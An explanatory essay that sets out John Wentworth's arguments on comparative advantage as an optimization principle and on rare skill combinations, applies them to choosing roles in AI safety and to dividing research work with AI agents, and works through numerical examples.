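# John Wentworth on comparative advantage and choosing what to work on in AI alignment

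## Comparative advantage as a rule for using resources

Comparative advantage is a principle in economics about who should produce what. Textbooks usually use it to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one makes every product with less labour than the other. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the principle does not depend on trade, and that anyone with limited resources can use it to decide what to use each one for. People in AI safety draw on that argument, and on a 2019 essay by Wentworth about rare combinations of skills, when they choose what to work on.

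Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), host Daniel Filan introduced Wentworth as an independent researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved that certain conditions guarantee a translation between the internal concepts of two agents who make the same predictions. The argument about comparative advantage requires only elementary economics and doesn't depend on that work.

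### Ricardo's two countries

The opportunity cost of something is the next best use of the time or resources it takes. A person has an absolute advantage in a product when they can make more of it than another person can with the same time or resources, and a comparative advantage when they can make it at a lower opportunity cost. The same definitions apply to places and other resources.

The standard illustration comes from the economist David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ricardo supposed that a certain quantity of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, while a certain quantity of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal has the absolute advantage in both. But the 90 Portuguese who make the cloth could have made nine-eighths of that quantity of wine, while the 100 English workers could have made only five-sixths.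 England therefore gives up less wine to make the cloth, so it has the comparative advantage in cloth.

Suppose each country begins by making one lot of each good, and the labour needed per lot stays constant. England employs 220 workers and Portugal 170. Together they make two lots of cloth and two of wine. If England then makes only cloth and Portugal only wine, the same workers produce 2.2 lots of cloth and 2.125 of wine. This is more of both goods, so the first arrangement wasted labour. Economists call the set of arrangements without such waste the Pareto frontier. On it, making more of one good means making less of another.

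Ricardo also applied the idea to individuals in a footnote. One man is better than another at making both hats and shoes, by a fifth in hats and by a third in shoes. Ricardo suggested that both would benefit if the better man made only shoes and the other made only hats. If the other man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in some period, the better man can make 18 hats or 20 pairs. For each pair of shoes he makes, the better man gives up nine-tenths of a hat, while the other man gives up a whole one.

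### Salt, force and inequality

In the third volume of *Civilization and Capitalism*, the French historian Fernand Braudel called Ricardo's result a "pseudo-theorem". He objected that the worldwide division of labour was never an agreement between equals who could revise it at will. Wentworth opened *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade* (2020) with this passage. He thinks Braudel is probably the most impressive historian he has read, and reasoned that if Braudel could misunderstand the principle, other people probably did too.

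Braudel's historical objection has some support. Watson (2015) argues that the trade behind Ricardo's example was far from free, and traces it to gunboat diplomacy, England's attempt to take a larger share of the slave trade, and Brazilian gold mined by enslaved people. Wentworth doesn't dispute this history, but answers that the principle never required trade to be free or equal.

His main example is a simplified salt trade. Farmers far inland need salt to preserve food and have no local source. Ships carry salt far more cheaply than people can haul it overland, so a government that controls the river can seize a monopoly and charge the farmers a very high price. This is close to extortion, but the monopolist profits only because the opportunity cost of salt is lower at the mine than on the farms. Farmers who could produce salt at the mine's opportunity cost would not buy it from the monopolist,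 and if the mine's opportunity cost were as high as the farmers', nobody would supply it.

The second example is the Atlantic slave trade. Kidnapping people could be profitable anywhere, which does not explain why traders paid to ship them across an ocean when they might have forced them to work on plantations in Africa. Wentworth attributes this to the Americas having more land and fewer people to work it, which made labour worth more there. Without that difference, shipping people across the Atlantic would not have been profitable, though slavery itself might still have been.

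Some readers thought Wentworth had left politics out. One pointed out that British rule in India sustained its salt monopoly by forbidding people to collect salt that lay within easy reach, so the scarcity came from law and not from differences in cost. Wentworth replied that he had not meant India, and noted that Chinese governments had profited from salt and iron monopolies a millennium earlier. He also said that comparative advantage concerns how much people produce in total, which is separate from who gets the gains, where force can decide everything. The post leaves this distinction implicit. He added that when a profit depends on goods moving in both directions, some comparative advantage must lie behind it. That test is weak because, as the same reader observed, a looting army also carries equipment out and goods home. The objection doesn't undermine the distinction between total output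 and its division, which is enough to answer Braudel.

### The dictator's islands

Wentworth then removes trade. He imagines himself as the dictator of a small archipelago with two industries, bananas and construction. He owns both, and an international embargo rules out foreign trade. He wants as much construction as possible, but his builders have to eat, so he must order some people to grow bananas. For this work, he should use the people and islands with the largest comparative advantage in growing bananas.

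Wentworth gives no figures, but an invented example makes the order easier to follow. In a week Ana can grow 12 crates of bananas or build 6 walls, and Ben can grow 8 crates or build 2 walls. The islands need 8 crates. The dictator gets more walls by having Ben grow them, even though Ana grows bananas faster, because growing a crate takes time in which Ana could build half a wall and Ben only a quarter of one. With Ben growing the bananas, Ana builds 6 walls. If Ana grew them instead, she would need two-thirds of the week and could build 2 walls in the rest, while Ben built 2 more, for a total of 4.

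The dictator in this story uses comparative advantage only to deploy what he already controls, without anyone selling, bargaining or consenting. Wentworth therefore concludes that comparative advantage is "a principle of optimization". Producing on the Pareto frontier means specializing by comparative advantage, regardless of who gives the orders or why.

The economist Jon Murphy argues in Econlib's *Confusions About Comparative Advantage* (2024) that the theory explains how people trade and does not prescribe how they should. He adds that, strictly speaking, only individuals have a comparative advantage, because only individuals weigh alternatives and choose. His view is closer to Wentworth's than it looks, because both rely on comparing opportunity costs. Murphy describes how that comparison guides people who are free to trade, while Wentworth tells a planner to use it.

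### The general rule

The first commenter on the post complained that it never stated the principle for more than two goods and two producers. Wentworth replied that he had left out the mathematics on purpose, and then gave it.

Suppose production is on the Pareto frontier. With many goods the frontier is a surface, and its slope at any point gives the rates at which people must give up one good to get more of another. These rates work as implicit prices, even if no money changes hands. At these prices, the chosen point has a higher total value than any other point the available resources could reach, so every resource should go to the use in which its output is worth most. If p(j) is the implicit price of good j, and a worker can make a(j) units of it with one unit of effort, the worker should make the good for which p(j) × a(j) is largest.

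With two goods, this reduces to the textbook rule. A worker should make cloth when p(cloth) × a(cloth) exceeds p(wine) × a(wine). In other words, the wine the worker gives up for each piece of cloth, a(wine)/a(cloth), must be less than the price of cloth in wine. In Ricardo's example, at any price between five-sixths and nine-eighths of a lot of wine per lot of cloth, all the English make cloth and all the Portuguese make wine.

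In Wentworth's example, the implicit prices of apples, oranges and bananas are 1, 2 and 3, so in the system as a whole, producing one more apple means giving up half an orange or a third of a banana. However, one grower faces different trade-offs.

| Good | Implicit price | Output from one unit of effort | Value of that output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oranges | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bananas | 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |

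The grower should produce only oranges. Bananas are the worst choice despite having the highest price, because this grower gives up four apples for each banana, while the system as a whole gives up only three. A second grower, who is not in Wentworth's example, is worse at everything and can produce half an apple, a quarter of an orange or a fifth of a banana with the same effort. These are worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 apples, so the second grower should produce bananas, despite being worse at growing them than the first.

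The rule relies on prices, which depend on which point of the frontier people want. A dictator who wants more buildings and fewer bananas has chosen a different point, with different prices, and may have to reassign some workers. The rule doesn't determine which point to choose. A commenter on Dynomight's *Comparative advantage and when to blow up your island* (2020), an earlier introduction to the subject, raised a related worry, arguing that with many goods, planning even one person's time becomes a linear programming problem (maximizing a sum within fixed limits), and that such problems have no simple formula. But someone who can buy and sell at fixed prices and cares only about income can maximize it by spending all their time on whatever earns most per hour. The hard part is finding the right prices, because they depend on what everyone else can do.

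Wentworth also listed the rule's assumptions. Goods, time and other resources must be continuously divisible. Production must be independent, meaning that what one worker makes in an hour does not depend on what the others are doing. The frontier must be concave, or bulge outward, so that the more of one good people already make, the more of the others they must give up to make another unit. Output does not have to rise in proportion to effort.

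Concavity is the least intuitive of these. A workshop might be able to make 10 chairs or 10 tables in a month, but only 3 of each if it makes both, because switching wastes time. At a price of 1 each, the mixed output is worth 6 and 10 of either is worth 10. No set of prices makes the mixed month the most valuable option, even if the owner needs some of both. Wentworth observed that choosing at random makes the frontier concave on average, since a coin toss between the two extremes gives an expected 5 chairs and 5 tables. But an owner who needs both this month would still get only one.

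### Objections to the wider meaning

Several readers felt that Wentworth was using Ricardo's term for a different idea. One argued that the salt miners and farmers deal only with a merchant, not with each other, and that the merchant has an absolute advantage in delivered salt. Another said that Ricardo's model was meant to show that two parties could gain peacefully, and that the concept loses its purpose without peaceful trade. Wentworth answered that Ricardo's intentions matter about as little to modern economics as Kepler's or Newton's do to modern physics.

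That is enough to defend the mathematics, and the merchant does not change it, because carrying salt is another use of resources with its own opportunity cost. Ricardo's intentions are less certain than his defenders in the thread assumed. Morales Meoqui (2023) argues that Ricardo used the four numbers only to show that the labour spent on goods from different countries does not determine their relative value, and that economists have misread them as a law of comparative advantage since the nineteenth century. Most economists still interpret the passage as stating that law.

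A more damaging complaint was that the wider concept is empty. The reader who missed peaceful trade asked what it adds to say that in the Hundred Years' War the English had a comparative advantage in archers and the French in armoured knights, when both sides could see that without the concept. Wentworth turned to an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, about a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, a liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves 1, and training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100. An administrator who spends well will act as if a life had a single price, say $500,000, and will buy only the things that save lives for less than that, and all of them. At that price, the administrator buys the dialysis machine and the training but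 not the transplant.

The reader replied that they would have called this "weighing my options". That is a fair remark about vocabulary, but unlike ordinary weighing, the rule requires every decision to use the same price. A hospital that pays for the liver and turns down ten dialysis machines has saved 1 life with money that could have saved 30, and if different committees make the two decisions, it may never notice.

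The same reader then raised a better objection: sometimes no coherent price exists. A very effective project may cost more than the whole budget, or nobody may be able to estimate its chance of success. Even when each project is affordable, there may be no price that selects the best combination. Suppose there are three indivisible projects and a budget of $10 million. The first costs $6 million and saves 90 lives; the other two cost $5 million each and save 70 lives each. The first saves the most lives per dollar, but it leaves too little money for either of the others, so funding it saves 90 lives, while funding the other two would save 140. Any price per life that approves those two also approves the first. Wentworth's assumption of divisible goods excludes such cases, so the objection limits where the rule applies but doesn't refute it. Unknown chances of success are a harder problem,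 because the rule needs an estimate of output to multiply by a price.

### Applying the rule to one's own work

In the post, Wentworth writes about salt, slavery, bananas and buildings, not careers or research. Others have extended the rule to people's own effort. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, for instance, applies the concept to jobs in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.

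The first commenter under Wentworth's post was thinking about careers and called the familiar advice to find one's comparative advantage "extremely weak" once there are more than two goods. Wentworth's general rule partly answers this, since his fruit grower is one person deciding how to spend effort. But the grower knows the prices and how much fruit an hour will yield. Someone who sells work on a market can at least look at wages. One commenter on Dynomight's post noted that no market pushes people toward their comparative advantage in unpaid work such as household chores, so thinking about it deliberately is worth more there. Another wondered whether the principle is good advice for individuals in the community that works on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and guessed that other considerations might outweigh it. A researcher in that community has to estimate both what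 each kind of work is worth to the field and how much of it they could do.

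## Dividing research work by opportunity cost

Wentworth did not write a procedure for making these estimates, but his general rule suggests one for a research team:

1. List the outputs the team needs, such as experiments, written reports or trained newcomers.
2. Estimate how much of one output each person would give up to produce another.
3. Find the scarce output, the one that is holding up the rest.
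4. Assign each output to the people who give up least to produce it, then move people toward the scarce one until it no longer holds up the rest.
5. Repeat this when people join, leave or learn, or when the team needs something different.

### Two researchers and one tired one

Suppose Ana and Ben, from the banana islands, now write papers together. Each paper needs one experiment and one report. The table shows how many experiments or how many reports each person could produce in a month by doing only that task. The numbers are again invented.

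| Person | Experiments | Reports | Reports given up per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Ana has the absolute advantage in both tasks. If they each worked alone, she would spend half the month on each task and finish 2 papers. Ben would need three-quarters of the month for experiments and finish 0.75 of a paper, for a total of 2.75 papers.

Ben gives up three reports for each experiment he runs and Ana gives up one, so Ben should write the reports. If he only wrote and Ana only ran experiments, they would have 4 experiments but only 3 reports, enough for 3 papers. Ana should therefore write some reports too. If she spends seven-eighths of her time on experiments and the rest on writing, they finish 3.5 papers. If Ben did only experiments, they could finish at most 2.5, fewer than they would finish by working separately.

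Ana does some of both tasks in the best plan, so her trade-off sets their relative value. One experiment is worth one report, and each is worth half a paper, so Ben's month is worth 1.5 papers if he writes and 0.5 if he experiments. The estimates can also be quite wrong without changing the plan. Ben should write whether he would run one experiment in a month or two, because writing is the better use of his time as long as he would run fewer than three.

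The same numbers can apply to one person. Suppose a researcher's fresh hours in a month are enough for 4 experiments or 4 reports, and the tired hours are enough for 1 experiment or 3 reports. Spending the tired hours on writing and seven-eighths of the fresh hours on experiments, with the rest on writing, produces 3.5 papers. Spending the tired hours on experiments and five-eighths of the fresh hours on writing, with the rest on experiments, produces 2.5. The first plan produces more because the two kinds of hours have different opportunity costs, even though there is no second person to trade with.

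### When a role has room for one person

In these examples a report is useless without an experiment. When outputs add up instead, people may not need to consider each other at all. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours showed this in its 2018 article *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, using an example of two people choosing between research and outreach. A table in the article gives the units of impact each person would have in each role.

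| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If impact adds up, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, for a total of 11. But suppose a second person in either role would add nothing. The total is then 8 with Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, and 6 if they swap. Dave should therefore do research, even though he is better at outreach than at research and Carlie is better than him at both.

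Wentworth's rule gives the same answer, because the implicit prices have changed. In the first case, a place in outreach has a price of zero, since Carlie can take one without keeping Dave out. In the second, there is only one place, and the pair could charge for it in units of impact. Carlie gains 5 units by doing outreach instead of research, and Dave gains 3, so at any price between 3 and 5, Carlie takes the place and Dave does research.

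The appendix to the article gives Dave 3 for outreach instead of 4, which can change the job he should do. The numbers in the appendix measure amounts of research and outreach, and several formulas are used to convert them into impact. One multiplies total research by total outreach. With Dave at 3, putting him in research produces 7 × 1 = 7 and putting him in outreach produces 2 × 3 = 6, so he should do research. With Dave at 4, the second figure becomes 8, so he should do outreach.

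For each unit of research given up, Carlie produces 3.5 units of outreach, while Dave produces 3 in the appendix and 4 in the main table. Ricardo's comparison would therefore give Dave the comparative advantage in outreach in the main table. 80,000 Hours puts him in research there because it defines comparative advantage as the job with the highest impact once people coordinate. When two people must each take a different job full-time, the best arrangement depends on differences in impact, not ratios.

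80,000 Hours lists conditions under which people should take each other's options into account. The roles must have diminishing returns, meaning each further person adds less than the one before, or complementarity, meaning two kinds of work make each other more valuable. Its example of complementarity has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, who have different abilities this time. Each can work directly on a problem, at a cost of $2, or earn money to pay for others to do so. A Carlie produces 3 units of value or earns $4, and a Dave produces 1 unit or earns $2. If all the Daves earn, they can pay for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn instead, they can pay for the other 40 people, who produce only 60 units. The Daves should earn, even though they earn less, because they give up half a unit of value per dollar and the Carlies give up three-quarters.

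The community must also respond to what each person chooses. If Dave is going to do outreach regardless, Carlie would add nothing there and should do research. Wages don't show how much good a job does, so the community has to rely on surveys, conversations and hiring managers. 80,000 Hours judged that the effective altruism community is at least somewhat responsive. It was less sure how much comparative advantage matters in large groups, where adding one person to a role may hardly change the value of adding another.

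The result does not hold when returns are increasing. Another formula in the appendix adds the square of total research to the square of total outreach. Under this formula, Carlie and Dave produce 100 if they both do outreach but only 50 if they divide the roles, because each person in outreach makes the other more valuable there. As with the workshop's chairs and tables, no set of prices would favour a mixture. A new research team may be in this position if several people must work on one problem before any of them makes progress.

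The method is easiest to use when the people involved know each other. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague named Matt each considered running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive. 80,000 Hours notes that, leaving aside what Matt could do, Todd might have had more impact by earning.

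### What applicants cannot see

In 2022 a hiring manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism argued in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* that the concept of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them. Some prospective employees reasoned that because they were the best in the world at optimizing their company's obscure database, they should stay and do that. The hiring manager replied that they were considering what they could supply but not what the world needed. An average graphic designer in the right organisation may do more good than an excellent database specialist in the wrong one.

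These applicants had mistaken an absolute advantage for a comparative one. The rule already accounts for demand through the implicit price. But the hiring manager also pointed out that applicants rarely know who else has applied, so they can't calculate their comparative advantage even if they understand the concept. The post makes an exception for two friends who are the only candidates for the same two jobs, which is Carlie and Dave's situation.

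The hiring manager's answer was to apply and let the organisation compare the candidates. A software engineer who commented on the post had been doing something like this. The engineer considered programming their stronger skill, but had little luck applying for programming jobs in effective altruism and kept winning small prizes in its writing contests. Programmers are common in that community, so the engineer may have learned something about demand from these results that they could not have worked out alone. A few rejections and prizes are weak evidence, though, and applying takes time that the engineer could have spent on other work.

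80,000 Hours also suggests asking hiring managers how much impact the applicant would have in the role and how much the next-best candidate would have. To get a number, the applicant can ask how large a yearly donation the organisation would accept in place of their work. They can also ask what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. If the runner-up would go on to something equally valuable, the field loses little when the applicant takes the job. An applicant who can't get answers should start with the job they would choose if nobody else responded, and adjust that choice as evidence comes in.

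### Which roles are scarce

Anyone choosing a role in AI safety also has to guess what the field needs most. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, spring 2026) collects about three years of posts and documents on hiring. Young researchers are in good supply. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, even though many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

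Organisations find it harder to recruit senior researchers who can work independently and supervise those graduates. Research managers are especially hard to find. A good one doesn't have to be a great researcher, so some people who plan to do research could achieve more by managing it. Senior operations staff are also scarce, and an organisation without a capable head of operations may not be able to hire more researchers. Between 30 and 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and they pass over promising projects because they don't have time to assess them.

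A shortage of people for a role raises its implicit price, but the rule multiplies that price by how much a particular person would produce in it. Vacancies for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the requirements. A recent graduate who would run operations badly should leave that work to others, just as the fruit grower in Wentworth's example should leave bananas to other growers.

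Opportunity cost may also explain why foundations hire inexperienced grantmakers. One grantmaker told Zurek that the field usually loses too much when an effective senior person moves into grantmaking, because senior people are scarce everywhere. A junior person may be worse at the job and still be the right choice, as Dave was for research. The grantmaker had entered the profession early, which gave them a personal reason to find this convincing. Other critics worry that people who fund policy work have too little experience doing it.

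The evidence has large gaps, many of which Zurek points out. There is little public information about what policy organisations need, no reliable published estimate of how many people work full-time on AI safety in 2026, and no data on whether the field has enough founders. Much of the material comes from a few sources, particularly the MATS research fellowship and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Zurek had been in the field for four months. Several sources describe shortages of managers and experienced staff, which makes those shortages plausible, but no one has estimated how much more a research manager adds than another researcher.

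### Sharing the work with AI agents

AI agents now do part of the research at large AI companies, and do some tasks much better than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

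The company cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Part of the improvement could therefore come from people applying the rule as they learn where agents have the advantage. The same report also gives a rough idea of how much human labor people would trade for agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent, given a hypothetical choice, would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

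To decide whether a person or an agent should do a task, a manager needs to know the agent's success rate, how long a person would take, and how much time someone would spend checking the agent's work. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI found that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. High-level planning accounted for very little of what its agents wrote.

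Judgment is one of those bottlenecks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that, for now, people should spend more of their time choosing questions and checking results, and leave more of the coding and monitoring to agents.

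Agents can also change how people should divide work. Suppose they help Ana run 6 experiments a month instead of 4, and Ben 6 instead of 1, but don't help either of them write faster. In the time an experiment now takes, Ana could write two-thirds of a report and Ben only half of one, so the comparative advantage in experiments has passed to Ben, even though Ana runs them just as fast. If Ben keeps writing full-time, they can finish 4.2 papers a month. If Ana writes full-time and Ben spends seven-ninths of his time on experiments, they can finish about 4.7.

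Such plans may need revising every few months. The researchers described by The Rundown AI complained about agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. A junior researcher who trains for a task that agents do badly today may find that agents do it well by the time the training ends.

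If agents became better than people at every research task, people would still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, provided agents' time remained limited and their trade-offs differed from people's. People could still use the rule to find the best use of their effort, but that effort might not be worth much. If anyone could order a report as good as Ben's from an agent for $10, his three reports a month would be worth at most $30, even if writing them was still the best use of his time.

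## Finding a combination of skills that few others have

Ana and Ben could divide the work on their papers because one person can write up an experiment that another has run. Other problems are harder to divide because only someone who knows two fields will see the solution. Wentworth wrote about the people who can solve such problems in *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019), a year before his post on comparative advantage.

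He began with a principle he called generalized efficient markets, which is that if there were an easy way to gain a lot of money or status, someone would already have taken it. In his example, a $100 bill dropped in a crowded New York railway station does not stay on the floor for long. One way around the principle is to be the best in the world at a relevant skill. A handful of trading firms make a lot of money by being faster than everyone else in their market. Wentworth also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove for about 150 years. He thought he was unlikely ever to prove it, but that the mathematician Terence Tao might.

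It is hard to become one of the world's top experts in either proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, or macroeconomic modelling. Wentworth argues that it is much easier to become good enough at both that nobody else is better at both. Such a person is on the Pareto frontier of the two skills, and is the best-qualified person in the world for some problems that apply macroeconomic models to protein data.

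### Elbow room and problem density

Being on the frontier may be worth very little. Wentworth imagines being on the frontier of Bayesian statistics and gerontology, the study of ageing, with two close rivals. One is slightly better at statistics and slightly worse at gerontology, and for the other, the reverse is true. He would be the best person for only a tiny range of problems. He calls the distance from the nearest rivals "elbow room".

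In an invented example, Eva scores 6 out of 10 in both statistics and gerontology, Finn scores 8 and 2, and Gita scores 2 and 8. Suppose first that strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other, so that a person's value on a problem is a weighted sum of the two scores. If statistics has weight w and gerontology has weight 1 − w, Eva's value is always 6. Finn's is 2 + 6w, which is less than 6 when w is below two-thirds. Gita's is 8 − 6w, which is less than 6 when w is above one-third. Eva is therefore the best of the three when w is between one-third and two-thirds.

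If Finn now scores 7 and 5, and Gita 5 and 7, Eva is still on the frontier, because neither rival matches her in both skills. But Finn's value is now 5 + 2w and Gita's is 7 − 2w, so Eva beats Finn only when w is below a half and beats Gita only when w is above a half. All three tie at exactly a half, so no value of w makes Eva strictly the best.

On other problems, the weaker skill limits the result, however strong the other is. Eva then beats both pairs of rivals, although her lead shrinks from 4 points to 1. A third possibility is that each problem requires a minimum whole-number score in each skill. The last column of the table shows how many pairs of minimum scores only Eva meets.

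| Rivals' scores | Weightings for which Eva is best | Result when the weaker skill limits it | Pairs of minimum scores that only Eva meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) and (2, 8) | Middle third | Eva 6, rivals 2 | 16 |
| (7, 5) and (5, 7) | None | Eva 6, rivals 5 | 1 |

If a problem requires a minimum score in each skill, anyone who is alone at their point on the frontier can solve at least one kind of problem that nobody else can, one whose minimums equal their own scores. Wentworth's claim about being best-qualified for "some" problems holds in this sense. It can fail if performance depends on a weighted sum of the scores instead.

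The range Eva has to herself must also contain useful problems. Wentworth calls this problem density. He thought that table tennis combined with sprinting offered few such problems, that statistics with gerontology was more promising, and that cryptography with monetary economics was probably especially rich in them at the time.

### Counting the combinations

Wentworth argues that there are too many combinations of skills for people to have claimed all the large gains from rare ones, even though the principle of efficient markets suggests they should have. With 100 specialties, only 100 people can be the best in one, but he counts 10,000 pairs, a million triples and something like 10^30 combinations of any size.

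The first two figures are 100 squared and 100 cubed, which count the same combination more than once and include combinations that repeat a specialty. There are 4,950 distinct pairs and 161,700 distinct triples. The last figure is about right, since 2^100 is roughly 1.27 × 10^30. But most of those combinations contain around 50 specialties, and nobody can master 50. There are about 79 million combinations of up to five specialties, far fewer than there are people.

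Wentworth notes that each frontier also has room for several people. If the two skills are unrelated, the estimate is about 23. When all 8 billion people are ranked from best to worst at the first skill, the person in fifth place is on the frontier only if they are better at the second skill than the four people above them, and the chance of that is one in five. Adding up everyone's chances (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on) gives about 23 people. Across 4,950 pairs of skills, that makes more than 100,000 places, though one person can hold several.

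More skills make the frontier more crowded, and the same calculation gives about 270 people for three unrelated skills. One commenter on the post argued that someone who read the Wikipedia overviews of a million fields could reach the frontier of all of them, but that this would have no practical use. Reaching a frontier is therefore a poor goal in itself, because anyone can do it by adding enough skills.

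Besides the sheer number of combinations, the risk of starting over in a new field keeps people from trying them. Another commenter described someone with a new PhD in monetary economics, who can expect a comfortable career but would have to start from nothing in proteomics, with a high risk of finding no breakthrough there. Choosing the fields may be the hardest part. If nobody can tell in advance which pairs offer many problems to work on, large gains remain hard to find, and the strategy is still subject to the principle of efficient markets.

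### When the work cannot be divided

A rare combination of skills matters when the parts of a problem can't be separated. People often describe such a combination as a comparative advantage, but comparative advantage is about how to share out parts that can be separated. If a problem in gerontology splits cleanly into a statistical part and a biological part, the original Finn and Gita can take one each and work at level 8, while Eva can offer only level 6.

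One commenter gave the example of a book that teaches programming. The best programmer in a group may write badly, and the best writer may be unable to program, so someone who is decent at both could be the best author. The programmer and the writer could collaborate, but the writer would have to understand the code well enough to explain it.

Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, used both ideas in a comment on the post. He wrote that he was very far from being the best YouTuber or the most knowledgeable person on AI safety, but was probably the best AI safety YouTuber because nobody else was trying to combine the two. He added that several people were better than him at both AI safety and communication and could do his job better if they wanted to, but that they were busy with other work, which he thought was probably more important.

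Miles was not on the frontier by Wentworth's definition, but he could still be the best person available, because those ahead of him had a higher opportunity cost. People at the frontier can work on only a few problems at a time, so they leave some nearby problems for others. If the field has ten good problems a year and the people who are best at them have time for three, seven remain. This makes the strategy open to many more people than Wentworth's title suggests. A person's position therefore depends on what better-qualified people choose to do, which can change.

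### How rare the combination has to be

Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist, had earlier advised people who could not become the best at one thing to get into the top quarter at two or more. A commenter calculated that being unique among 7 billion people this way would take about 16 unrelated skills, since singling out one person takes about 32.7 bits of information and being in the top quarter at a skill provides only 2. The commenter doubted that many important problems require a mediocre grasp of 16 fields and no more than that in any of them.

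Two skills at that level narrow 8 billion people to 500 million, and greater expertise narrows them much faster. Being in the top thousandth at a skill gives someone about 10 bits, so only about 8 people on Earth would be in the top thousandth at three unrelated skills. Someone who added a fourth would probably be the only person with that combination.

These calculations assume the skills are unrelated, but many skills are correlated. One commenter observed that the world's greatest gerontologist is probably very good at statistics, and that a great statistician could interpret gerontological data better than most people. Correlation brings rivals closer to Eva and leaves fewer places on the frontier. If everyone ranked the same in both skills, the frontier would have only one place, held by the person who was best at both. Specialization sometimes has the opposite effect. Almost nobody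 studies both topology and anthropology, so an expert in both is rarer than the calculation suggests, though that person still needs a problem to solve.

Skills can also become correlated because combining them is valuable. An academic who commented on the post described what would happen if statistics turned out to be very useful in gerontology. Universities would add statistics to their gerontology courses, journals would publish more statistical papers, and laboratories would prefer applicants who knew the methods. Eventually every gerontologist would need statistics, and knowing it would no longer set anyone apart. On this view, a person can stand out only by arriving early, having skills that are very hard for others to acquire, or choosing a niche that few people want.

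This seriously limits Wentworth's claim that such opportunities are in no danger of running out, though the limit may take a long time to matter. Another commenter quoted the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had seen researchers from two fields rush into a new field between them. In his experience, almost none of them learned the other field in depth, and the few who did often achieved spectacular results. If that is typical, a combination of skills can stay rare for years after it becomes fashionable.

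The same academic had deep training in one field and reasonable training in a very different one. They were probably among the best few people in the world at the combination, but could see no problems to work on where the two fields met. They also disputed Wentworth's remark that academics can easily find good problems by working with another department. Much successful interdisciplinary work, they argued, brings together people with already similar skills, such as applied mathematicians and theoretical physicists. A chemist and a sociologist would each need an intensive course in the other's subject before they could tell whether they had anything to work on together.

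Some readers had done better. Eric S. Raymond, a writer on software, credited his fame to applying anthropology, evolutionary psychology and economics to software engineering, though he said it had not made him rich. Another commenter, an above-average programmer and musician who had learned about business from their parents, built a successful company selling music notation software. People for whom the strategy worked are more likely to write in praise of it, so these stories show only that it can work. Wentworth's own evidence, the reputation of interdisciplinary research and of taking science from the laboratory to the market, is open to the same bias.

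### Problems that nobody has the skills to solve

The large number of possible skill combinations makes it easier to find a niche, but harder to find someone with all the skills a given problem needs. As one commenter pointed out in 2019, if a problem requires statistics, gerontology, macroeconomics and chemistry, even the expert whose skills come closest may be a poor match. In 2024 the LessWrong writer Screwtape developed this into a reversal of Wentworth's argument, calling it a "curse of doom". Many problems that look easy go unsolved because they need a combination of ordinary skills that nobody has.

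Screwtape imagines that everyone has 100 points to spend on being good at things. Working at a professional level takes about 50, and leading experts spend about 75, because they need the rest to run their lives. On these numbers, being a professional at two things would leave no points for everyday life. Screwtape admits that the model is wrong, since some people are much more capable than others, but time is limited for everyone. The model helps explain why good written instructions for home repairs are hard to find, because the writer has to be good at both repairs and writing.

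The most obvious remedy is teamwork. A software company often has one founder who understands the technology and another who understands business. It is usually quicker to find an expert juggler than to turn a graphic designer into one. But a team may never form if nobody sees that the two skills together would solve the problem. For example, business graduates often misjudge what software can do easily, and programmers often misjudge what customers will pay for.

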